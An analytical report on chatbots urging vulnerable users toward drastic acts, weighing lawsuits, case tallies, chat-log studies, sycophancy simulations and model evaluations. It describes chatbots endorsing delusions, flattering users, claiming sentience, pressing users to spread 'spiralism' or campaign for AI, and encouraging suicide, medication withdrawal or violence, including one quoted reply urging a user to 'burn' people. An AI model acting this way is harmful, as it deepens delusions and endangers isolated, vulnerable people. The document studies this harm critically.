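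Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after discussing nihilism, death and suicide with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group behind his family's suit, accuses OpenAI of negligence. His father told KQED that the chatbot had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This describes an influence on his outlook, which would count as urging only if the chat log also contains some approval of suicide.

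Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after asking ChatGPT about combining drugs. His case shows how much a grade can depend on wording. CBS News says he used ChatGPT to get information, which would be grade 1. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT "actively recommended" the mixture, which would be grade 4. Published messages in which ChatGPT encourages his drug use suggest at least grade 3 on earlier occasions. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking.

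A court may still settle some of these questions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California has gathered many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, while state attorneys general pursue the company separately. The state suits rest mainly on what OpenAI told the public about safety, so a state could win without proving that a particular message led to a particular act.

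### People who only asked for information

Three attacks often appear on lists of chatbot harms but not in the count here.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up explosives and firearms. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. According to logs, ChatGPT had answered questions about weapons and timing from the accused, Phoenix Ikner. In both cases the published messages are grade 1, because the attacker already had a plan and used the chatbot roughly as he might have used a search engine.

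The third attack differs from the others because the families' main complaint is that OpenAI failed to warn the police. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", and she had opened another. According to Edelson PC, the families allege that a safety team wanted to notify the police and that OpenAI's leadership overruled it. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold for a credible and imminent threat. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. A failure to warn may be serious negligence, but it is not evidence about whether people do what chatbots urge.

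Adding the three attacks would increase the number of main cases from eleven to fourteen, which hardly affects a rate, but it would raise the number of deaths among people other than the users from one (Suzanne Adams) to eleven. It would also change what the rate measures, because a count that includes grade 1 has to include everyone who consulted a chatbot before a crime. As chatbots replace search engines, that will include a large share of people who plan crimes. These cases are also far more likely to come to light than a private decision to stop taking tablets, because police routinely search suspects' devices.

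The Florida case is excluded based on the evidence so far. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI, and if ChatGPT approved of the attack anywhere in the full log, the case will move to grade 3 and be counted.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "strong" means reporters have read the log or a large part of it. "Moderate" means the messages come from a complaint, or from excerpts that someone involved selected. "Weak" means the only evidence is a summary. The ratings cover what the chatbot wrote and what the user did, not whether one caused the other.

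| Case | Service | Grade | What the user did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalas, 2025 | Gemini | 4 (alleged) | Went armed to the Miami airport area; later killed himself | Moderate |
| Wongbandue, 2025 | Meta persona | 4 | Set out to meet an invented woman; died after a fall | Strong |
| Torres, 2025 | ChatGPT | 4 | Stopped medication, took more ketamine, withdrew from people | Strong |
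| Belgian man, 2023 | Chai | 3 | Killed himself | Moderate |
| Setzer, 2024 | Character.AI | 3 (doubtful) | Killed himself | Moderate |
| Raine, 2025 | ChatGPT | 3 | Killed himself | Moderate |
| Shamblin, 2025 | ChatGPT | 3 | Killed himself | Strong |
| Wan, 2026 | ChatGPT | 3 | Stopped epilepsy medication; died | Moderate |
| Soelberg, 2025 | ChatGPT | 2 | Killed his mother and himself | Moderate |
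| Brooks, 2025 | ChatGPT | 2 | Sent false warnings to officials | Strong |
| Alabama woman, 2025 | ChatGPT | 2 | Killed herself | Weak |

Eight of the eleven cases involve both urging by the chatbot and a drastic action by the user. In four of them, the chatbot fairly clearly helped cause the action: Gavalas's trip, Wongbandue's journey, and the changes that Torres and Wan made to their medication. The other four are suicides in which the user raised the idea first, and the chatbot's contribution could be anything from decisive to nil. The count from this table could therefore range from four to eight.

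Heavy use is the most consistent feature of these cases. Wan sent 1,500 messages a week, close to Chail's pace with Replika, and Brooks averaged 14 hours a day. The duration varied much more. Torres went from using the chatbot for spreadsheets to changing his medication in about a week, while Raine confided in ChatGPT for months. Long conversations may cause the harm, and OpenAI's admission about its safeguards partly supports this. But people in a crisis also talk more, so some of the heavy use may be a symptom of the crisis.

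Prior illness is common in these cases but not universal. Wongbandue was cognitively impaired, Raine had long had suicidal thoughts according to OpenAI, and the Belgian man was anxious before he used Eliza. Torres and Brooks had no known history of psychosis, so the vulnerable group should not be limited to people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Isolation may be a better marker. Gavalas was divorcing, Torres had just been through a break-up, and Wan had lost her job. In some cases the chatbot made the isolation worse. It told Torres to avoid people and allegedly discouraged Raine from confiding in his family.

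Six of the seven ChatGPT cases reached their crisis between April and August 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model. It was the default from May 2024 to August 2025, a period that accounts for roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's user-years. If all of ChatGPT's models had been equally risky, we would expect about two of the seven cases in that period.

Reporting may explain part of the excess. Journalists began looking for such stories in mid-2025, after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, and lawyers followed. Families also need time to find a log and file a suit (eight months in Wan's case), so more cases from 2026 will probably surface. I still expect some of the difference to be real, given what OpenAI said about the update, but seven cases are too few to estimate how much.

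The acts mostly harmed the people who carried them out. Nine of the eleven users died, and one of them killed another person. The acts achieved almost nothing for anyone else. The truck did not exist, the address was invented and the encryption was never broken. The main exception is that Torres contacted the press at ChatGPT's suggestion, which made his log public.

That pattern partly reflects how cases become known. After a death, the family can search the person's phone and has a reason to sue. Someone who gave money to a cause, quit a job or moved abroad because a chatbot recommended it would have little reason to call a lawyer, and might not consider it harm. This is a weaker explanation for why the missions failed. The chatbots were improvising stories and had no real-world plan, so a user who followed the instructions exactly would usually arrive to find nothing there.

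## Tallies of known cases and what they miss

The eleven cases in the last table have the best public records, but longer lists exist. A support group, a newspaper, two databases and a California court have each gathered cases of people who came to harm while using a chatbot. The researcher Adele Lopez has also searched social media for users who post on a chatbot's behalf. None of these efforts was designed to count consequential compliance.

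| Tally | Latest figure | What puts a case on it |
|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project, a support group | More than 400 cases and 17 deaths (May 2026) | A user or relative contacts the group |
| The New York Times | Nearly 50 crises, with three deaths (November 2025) | Reporters learn of a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT |
| OECD monitor and AI Incident Database | No usable total of people | A news article describes harm involving AI |
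| Coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI | About two dozen (July 2026) | Someone sues in California over harm from ChatGPT |
| Lopez's survey of "spiralism" | About 10,000 (2025, very uncertain) | A user publishes a chatbot's mystical messages |

### The support group, the press and the court

Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, started the Human Line Project in March 2025, while his uncle was in hospital. He began by collecting stories on Reddit, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. The group now offers online meetings, does research and works with lawyers who are suing AI companies.

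The group's early figures are for members. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) says the group had gathered data from about 200 members by December 2025. Michigan Public (2026) gave the same number in January and noted that some members were friends and relatives of users. An AFP report in Daily Sabah put the membership at 300 and said most members had used ChatGPT. The May 2026 figure of more than 400 is for cases, so the apparent doubling since the winter is partly due to the change in what was counted.

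The New York Times count is smaller and uses narrower criteria. In November 2025 the paper reported nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reporters looked into these cases themselves, which makes the count more reliable than one based on self-reports. But it counts crises rather than actions, so it doesn't show how many of these people did something drastic because ChatGPT urged them to.

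The databases count news stories. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is a single entry that covers at least 12 hospitalisations and one death, based mostly on the account of Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco. The same 12 patients also appear in a report held by the AI Incident Database, which mentions at least eight deaths linked to ChatGPT as well. Counting entries therefore understates the number of people affected, while adding up the figures within them overstates it because some people are counted twice. The criteria for inclusion are also loose. The OECD entry describes the chatbot's role as "indirect but pivotal", which would fit grade 2 as well as grade 4.

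Published totals for the lawsuits differ even for the same batch, though lawsuits should be the easiest cases to count. The San Francisco Superior Court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together suits from several counties. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the February order covered twelve cases, while Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) puts the first batch at ten. By July there were about two dozen cases, and observers expected 50 or more.

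According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the court found that the suits raised common questions of law and fact and were complex enough to handle together. That coordination is not evidence that the allegations are true. The proceeding covers only OpenAI, so it excludes the Gavalas suit against Google. The suits also differ in severity. Of seven that lawyers filed on one day in November 2025, four concerned suicides and three concerned people who had survived.

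### People who post for their chatbots

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) examines what chatbots were getting people to do. Lopez read hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. Many of these users believed that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being. The chatbots promoted an ideology that Lopez called spiralism. They wrote at length about "the Spiral", a vague symbol of AI consciousness and unity, and encouraged users to spread the word.

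Some users only posted the chatbot's messages. Others took on what Lopez calls a project, such as founding a Reddit community, publishing a manifesto, campaigning for AI rights or circulating prompts that would produce the same persona in other people's chatbots. The 2025 post describes the project as a very consistent stage. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, published in March 2026, Lopez puts it at about 30% of cases.

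According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), Lopez estimated that Reddit, Discord and three other platforms together had roughly 10,000 cases at some point in 2025. If 30% of those people had a project, that makes 3,000. ChatGPT had between 500 and 700 million weekly users that spring and summer, so roughly one user in 200,000 would have publicly had a project.

Many of the accounts got little or no engagement, according to Brinsa (2026) in *A Religion With No Church*, a blog post that draws on reporting by The Verge. Moderators of ordinary Reddit communities quickly shut the posts down, which is often why users founded their own communities. Much of the conversation there was users pasting in their chatbots' replies to other people's chatbots.

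The campaign to save GPT-4o was more successful. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and brought it back within days, after users protested. An OpenAI employee said GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages he received. But many people with no interest in the Spiral also missed the model, so it is hard to say how much the spiralists contributed.

Hardly any of this is drastic action. An online community takes time to start but is easy to abandon. Lopez thought psychosis was the exception among these users. The psychiatrist Pollak, in *Spiralware*, likewise treats delusions as the extreme end of a much wider range of experiences, many of which may be benign.

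The survey is still useful because it suggests that thousands of people will do something small and odd for a chatbot, compared with the handful known to have done something drastic. But it can't show how likely a user is to comply, because Lopez found people through their posts, and users who ignored a chatbot's request left no such posts. Some users had also asked for the persona by pasting in someone else's prompt. A commenter on Lopez's post argued that anyone who believed an AI was suffering would naturally try to help it. In that case, users acted mainly because of the false belief, and the chatbot's urging mattered little.

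### Cases missing from every list

A case can appear in a tally only if someone reads the conversation or the user talks about it. Companies hold the logs, but they may not act even on an alarming conversation. Brinsa reports an allegation in the Gavalas complaint that his messages set off 38 internal flags at Google and that the company never restricted his account.

For a suicide to be counted, relatives have to get into the phone, think to open the chatbot app and then decide to make the death public, which many families would rather not do. People who survive may be ashamed to come forward, and those who still believe what the chatbot told them have no reason to join a support group for people who have stopped believing.

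Acts that happen to do no damage are especially easy to miss. Brinsa retells a BBC report about a man in Northern Ireland whose Grok companion told him that people were coming to kill him. He went outside at three in the morning with a hammer and a knife, and nobody was there. He later said he could have hurt someone. If a stranger had walked past, the police might have a record of the case, but the public knows about it because he spoke to a journalist.

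The tallies may also miss cases outside the United States. Nine of the eleven main cases happened there, one in Canada and one in Belgium, although most chatbot users live outside the United States. If a fifth of users were American and the risk were the same everywhere, nine American cases would imply about 36 in other countries, where only two have become well known. The OECD's monitor collects articles in other languages. For example, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) includes Chinese-language reports from Taiwan and Hong Kong. But such reports don't add new cases if they cover American patients.

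### Cases that should count for less

Errors that inflate the tallies are easier to see. The Human Line Project relies on self-reports from users and relatives. It began vetting people before they join after hostile visitors disrupted early meetings, but this vetting can't establish that a chatbot caused a crisis. A person who has lost a job or a marriage may also find it easier to blame a chatbot than an illness.

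Lawyers add to the number of known cases by looking for clients. AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI* says the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed most of the early suits. The number of suits each month therefore depends heavily on how many clients these two groups could find and take on. The Human Line Project connects its members with lawyers, so some of those clients probably came from its list.

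One person can be on several lists. Allan Brooks helped found the Human Line Project, gave his chat log to The New York Times and is a plaintiff in the California proceeding. Adding the three totals would count him three times, although his case fell short of drastic action.

The lists also mix mild and severe harm. The 17 deaths are about 4% of the Human Line Project's 400 cases. The others include involuntary hospitalisations and disappearances, but also broken marriages, and in some the user may not have done anything a chatbot urged.

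These corrections could shrink the list of 400 a great deal, perhaps to a few dozen cases in which a user did something consequential at a chatbot's urging. The missing cases are a bigger source of uncertainty about the true total, because the corrections can remove at most 400 cases, while the lists set no upper limit on how many are missing.

### Estimating the unseen cases

A standard method can estimate how many members of a group nobody has seen. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

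Two lists of people work in the same way. Call the size of the first list n1, the size of the second n2, and the number of people on both m. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the share of it that is also on the first list (m/n2) should be close to the share of all cases on the first list (n1/N). Rearranging gives the estimated total:

**N = n1 × n2 / m**

In an invented example, one list has 400 people, another has 50, and 20 people are on both. The estimated total is 400 × 50 / 20 = 1,000. The lists contain 430 different people between them, so 570 would be missing from both. Because the overlap is only 20 people, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 1,300.

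The invented lists are similar in size to those of the Human Line Project and The New York Times, but the overlap is made up. Finding the real overlap would require comparing names, and neither organisation has published a full list. The estimate depends heavily on this number. An overlap of 10 would give 2,000 cases, and an overlap of 40 would give 500.

The formula also works only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other, and that is clearly false here. The Pulitzer Center has published the story of a Grok user who found the Human Line Project through a news article, and reporters find people to interview through the group.

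Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 400 of them on the support group's list. If reporters found 50 cases on their own, about 20 would also be on the group's list, and the formula would give the correct total, 400 × 50 / 20 = 1,000. Now suppose the group introduces the reporters to 25 of its members, and they find only the other 25 cases on their own. About 10 of those 25 will also be on the group's list, which brings the overlap to 35. The formula now gives 400 × 50 / 35, or about 570, which is about 430 too few. If all 50 had come through the group, the estimate would be 400, the number of cases already on the group's list.

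Some errors raise the estimate instead. A support group mainly attracts survivors, while a wrongful-death suit requires a death, so lists drawn from the two would share few people even if both were nearly complete. That small overlap inflates the estimated total. The same happens when one list uses pseudonyms and nobody notices that an entry on each list refers to the same person.

The worst problem is that the method misses people who could never have been on either list, such as a man whose family never opened his phone. If there were 5,000 more of them, the three numbers in the formula would be the same. At best, then, the method estimates how many cases might have come to light, and the true total could be several times higher. The estimate also depends on what the lists count. If they count crises, N is a number of crises, and only some of those will be drastic actions at a chatbot's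 urging.

### Why the totals keep rising

Growth in users explains little of the increase during 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 11% between late February and August, while the number of coordinated suits roughly doubled between February and July.

Delay explains more, since many of the first suits were about events in the spring and summer of 2025. A running total also can't fall, and the Human Line Project's would keep growing even if new cases had stopped a year ago, as long as people with old cases kept getting in touch. We would need the date of each crisis to tell whether harm is becoming more frequent, and the published totals don't include those dates.

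Lopez's evidence is better in this respect because social media posts have dates. Lopez found almost no such posts before January 2025, a few in the first months of that year, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Most of the press coverage came later, so it can't have set off the increase, and ChatGPT's user base did not multiply in a few weeks. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March was the cause.

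Imitation probably made the burst bigger, since users were sharing prompts, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lopez also got similar behaviour from a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the posts began, so a model can behave this way without having read about the Spiral.

The posts then became less common while the number of users kept growing. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral. Some decline was likely anyway, because people chosen at the height of their enthusiasm tend to lose interest. Still, TechRepublic reports that posts also dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, which again suggests that the model mattered.

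So the rise in spring 2025 was probably a real increase in events, at least for this mild kind of influence. The growth in the 2026 totals probably came more from lawyers and reporters finding old cases than from new ones. Still, Brisson told AFP that new cases were emerging despite OpenAI's changes, and AFP also reported a recent rise among Grok users.

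## What chatbots say to people in a spiral

Only chat logs, not the tallies, can show how often a chatbot urges a vulnerable user to act, which is the second of the three factors in the rate. In the most detailed study of such logs so far, Moore and colleagues examined the conversations of 19 people in delusional spirals.

### Nineteen chat logs

Some of the 19 users answered a survey that the researchers ran from September 2025 to January 2026 for users who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project or through journalists who had already looked into the events. The researchers left out logs in other languages, files they couldn't process, and logs with no sign of delusions. That left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Two users account for nearly half of the messages.

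The team read samples, listed 53 behaviours of users and chatbots, and narrowed the list to 28, which they call codes. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, or at least 9 for the more serious codes.

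To check the labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, with three people rating each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between the model and the human majority. That is respectable for such a vague task, but the model mostly erred by finding matches that the human majority did not. Among the 280 messages that the team picked at random, the model found a match in 49 and the human majority in only 25.

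The automatic counts are therefore probably too high, by amounts that vary by code. The shares below are averages across the 19 users, and the last column shows how many of the model's matches the human majority confirmed.

| Behaviour | Share of messages | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
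| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot praises or affirms the user | 65% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |

The figure for sentience looks sound, although it includes figurative statements, such as a chatbot saying it believes in the user "with every ounce of my soul". The figure for grand significance could easily be several times too high.

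Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 80% of chatbot messages had at least one marker of sycophancy, and in another that more than 70% did. The lower figure is an average across users, which may explain the gap. Both figures include messages that only restate what the user has just said, something many counsellors also do.

The share of messages that endorsed delusions was about twice as high for chatbots as for users. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and express their attachment.

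### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had labelled suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones, and the team then examined the chatbot's next few replies.

After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time. It encouraged or assisted self-harm 10% of the time, or in about seven of the 69 cases. After violent messages, the chatbot discouraged violence 17% of the time and encouraged or assisted it 33% of the time.

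That "third of cases" is about 28 of the 82 messages, and it is less reliable than it sounds. Only two of the 19 users sent more than four violent messages, so the figure mostly reflects a chatbot's replies to two people. Elsewhere, the paper gives 17% for encouragement, the same as for discouragement, so one number may be misplaced. The researchers also checked the users' violent messages by hand, but not all of the chatbot's replies. When they tested ten replies that the model had labelled as facilitating violence, a majority of the human reviewers agreed with the label on only three. If the same proportion of the 28 labels were right, the chatbot encouraged violence after about eight of the 82 messages, or 10%. Ten replies are too few for a reliable estimate, and the labels may be more accurate for replies that directly follow a threat.

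At least one of the replies clearly counts as urging. A user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. It wrote that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him. This reply is grade 3 on the scale of involvement because the user proposed the killing.

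The codes don't quite match this report's definition of urging. They cover instructions for violence as well as encouragement of it, so some matches may be grade 1. They also leave out some drastic actions. Under the researchers' instructions, a reply telling a user that they are legally free to stop taking their medication does not count as encouraging self-harm. No code covers urging someone to quit a job or leave on a mission.

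Across all the logs, the model labelled 179 chatbot messages as facilitating violence and 106 as facilitating self-harm. Together these made up about one in 700 chatbot messages, even among people in severe spirals. But these users sent thousands of messages each, and six of the 19 received at least five messages labelled as facilitating violence.

One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another decided to warn space agencies about a supposed discovery, a third tried to found a church, and a fourth began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

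### Why these logs cannot give a rate

All 19 people had come to harm, so the shares above are probably higher than they would be for vulnerable users in general, by an unknown amount.

The study also has no matched comparison group of people who sent as many messages to the same models about similar subjects but came to no harm. If their logs contained almost no encouragement, that would be good evidence that encouragement matters. Researchers outside the companies can't easily assemble such a group, because people who are content with their chatbot seldom donate their private conversations.

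Collecting more cases does not solve this problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users, relatives and others. Of these, 102 described delusions, and in 46% of those the person believed that the AI was conscious. The same theme appeared in nine of the 19 logs (47%), so the logs seem fairly typical of harmed users, but both samples consist of people who reported harm. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues also interviewed many of the people behind the logs, and according to Moore and colleagues the interviews supported the logs. That makes the logs less likely to be misleading about what happened, but the interviews added no new people to the sample.

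### How a spiral could feed itself

The usual explanation for a spiral is a loop. A user mentions an odd idea, perhaps as a joke or as part of a story. The chatbot agrees and adds detail. The user finds the idea more convincing and comes back with a stronger version, which the chatbot also accepts. The chatbot's agreement accumulates in the conversation, which makes further agreement more likely. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

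A simpler explanation is that the user may have got worse anyway, and the chatbot only echoed each stage. People have long built radio and television into their delusions, though neither can agree with them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the two explanations on the same 19 logs. Their statistical model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. It includes the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and the effect of each on their own later messages. When the researchers refitted the model without the chatbot's effect on the user, it predicted the users' messages much less well.

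Users had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted almost twice as long. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest, with a half-life of two and a half turns, and was the largest overall. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, while the user's messages raised those odds by about a quarter.

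So flattery in response to the latest message may be only part of the problem. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, its earlier replies help keep the delusion going. This fits the case of Allan Brooks, who recovered after taking his theory to Gemini, whose context contained none of ChatGPT's three weeks of agreement.

The analysis depends on timing, which cannot prove cause. A third factor, such as several nights without sleep, could make both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies stranger. The labelling could also create some of the pattern. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Mehta and colleagues point out that a proper experiment would be unethical because researchers would have to deliberately draw people into delusions.

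### A rational user can go wrong too

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether only a confused or credulous person could fall into such a loop. They simulated a user who always updates beliefs correctly by the rules of probability.

Suppose the user is unsure whether a vaccine is dangerous. In fact it is safe. The world supplies reassuring facts and worrying facts. If the vaccine is safe, 60% of the facts are reassuring, and if it is dangerous, 60% are worrying. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

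1. The user voices an opinion. A user who is 60% sure of danger says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced.
4. The user updates, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

A worrying fact is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous than if it is safe (0.6 divided by 0.4), so each one multiplies the user's odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% moves to 60% after one worrying fact, 69% after two and 77% after three. Each reassuring fact cancels one worrying fact. The user passes 99% when worrying facts outnumber reassuring ones by twelve.

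The table below shows how likely it is that the next fact will be worrying. The probabilities follow from the researchers' settings, on the assumption that a sycophantic chatbot is sycophantic in every reply.

| User's belief in danger | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic but truthful | Sycophantic and free to invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 69% | 40% | 49% | 69% |
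| 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 84% | 40% | 56% | 84% |

With an impartial chatbot, a chance run of worrying facts corrects itself, because the next fact is always more likely to be reassuring. With a sycophantic chatbot that states only true facts, the tipping point is about 71% confidence in the false belief. A user who passes it will hear more worrying facts than reassuring ones and will tend to drift further from the truth. Three worrying facts in a row at the start are enough to push the user past it. If the chatbot can invent facts, the tipping point is 50%, which is where the user begins.

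Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Hardly any users became that sure with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply out of ten misled significantly more users than the impartial one.

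Because the first simulated user was rational but wrong about the chatbot, the researchers also simulated one who knows that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. This user did far better but still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot, unless the sycophancy was so heavy that it was easy to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that told only selected truths did this user more harm than one that made things up, because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

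The simulation shows that a user can spiral without being mentally ill and without the chatbot saying anything false, but it can't show how often this happens. The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot. Most people have other sources, such as friends, doctors and newspapers, which probably explains why so few of them spiral even though chatbots are often sycophantic. The simulated user is most like someone who is isolated, as many of the people in the known cases were. The simulation also covers only beliefs, and a person can be certain of something false for years without doing anything drastic about it.

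### Do newer models encourage users less?

OpenAI's newer models do, by a wide margin. Other companies' models vary a great deal.

The best evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). It used 589 stretches of real conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 harmed users. Each model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then judged whether that reply showed any of 16 behaviours from the earlier study.

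| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Encouraging or assisting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 86% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | Below 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% | 12% |

New models should be compared with GPT-4o's second attempts rather than with the original replies. The researchers picked these stretches because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o did much better on its second attempt, although it had written most of the original replies. The live product may also have had memories or instructions that the test left out. Compared with GPT-4o's second attempts, GPT-5.4 still cut delusional content by about two-thirds and nearly eliminated encouragement of harm. If real conversations followed the same pattern, the chance that ChatGPT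 urges a vulnerable user to do something violent or suicidal would have fallen more than tenfold.

Newer and larger models weren't always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference. A Qwen model's written reasoning sometimes justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction, which is risky when the user has come to believe it is real.

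Long conversations remained a problem. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before a stretch of conversation, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points but had no measurable effect on how often the model encouraged harm.

*DelusionEval* has two weaknesses as a guide to present risk. Each model had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray, and the model might never have reached that point by itself. OpenAI has also since replaced GPT-5.4, its newest model in the test.

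A test in *JAMA Psychiatry* seems at first to contradict these results. Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages of the kind a person with psychosis might send and 79 neutral ones of similar length and style. They sent each message once, in a fresh conversation, to GPT-4o, the paid version of GPT-5 and the free version of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan there was no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 (*ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, 2026). The paid version of GPT-5 did better than the free product, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*.

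Reports disagree on the size of the effect. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 43 for the free version and 9 for paid GPT-5, while Dolan gives 26 and 8. If 5% of neutral messages drew a poor reply, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58% of psychotic ones did, which is about 12 times the rate, not 26 times.

More importantly, a reply could count as poor in this test because it missed the signs of illness or failed to suggest a doctor, even if it didn't encourage anything. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT often failed to recognise psychosis from a single message, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT urged users to act.

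OpenAI's own figures suggest another reason why GPT-5 might have looked no better than GPT-4o. The first version of GPT-5 did badly on the company's mental health test, and most of the improvement came with an update that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results for deliberately difficult conversations:

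| Subject | Poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | August GPT-5, automated score | October GPT-5, automated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

The automated score is the share of replies that fully complied with OpenAI's guidelines. The company estimates that, in actual use, the update cut replies that didn't fully comply by 65% for the first two subjects and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

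The clinicians' results are more believable than the automated scores, because OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and then built the automated test around them. The clinicians' more modest results show a large improvement over GPT-4o but not how many poor replies remained, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. As in the *JAMA Psychiatry* test, a reply could fall short without encouraging anyone.

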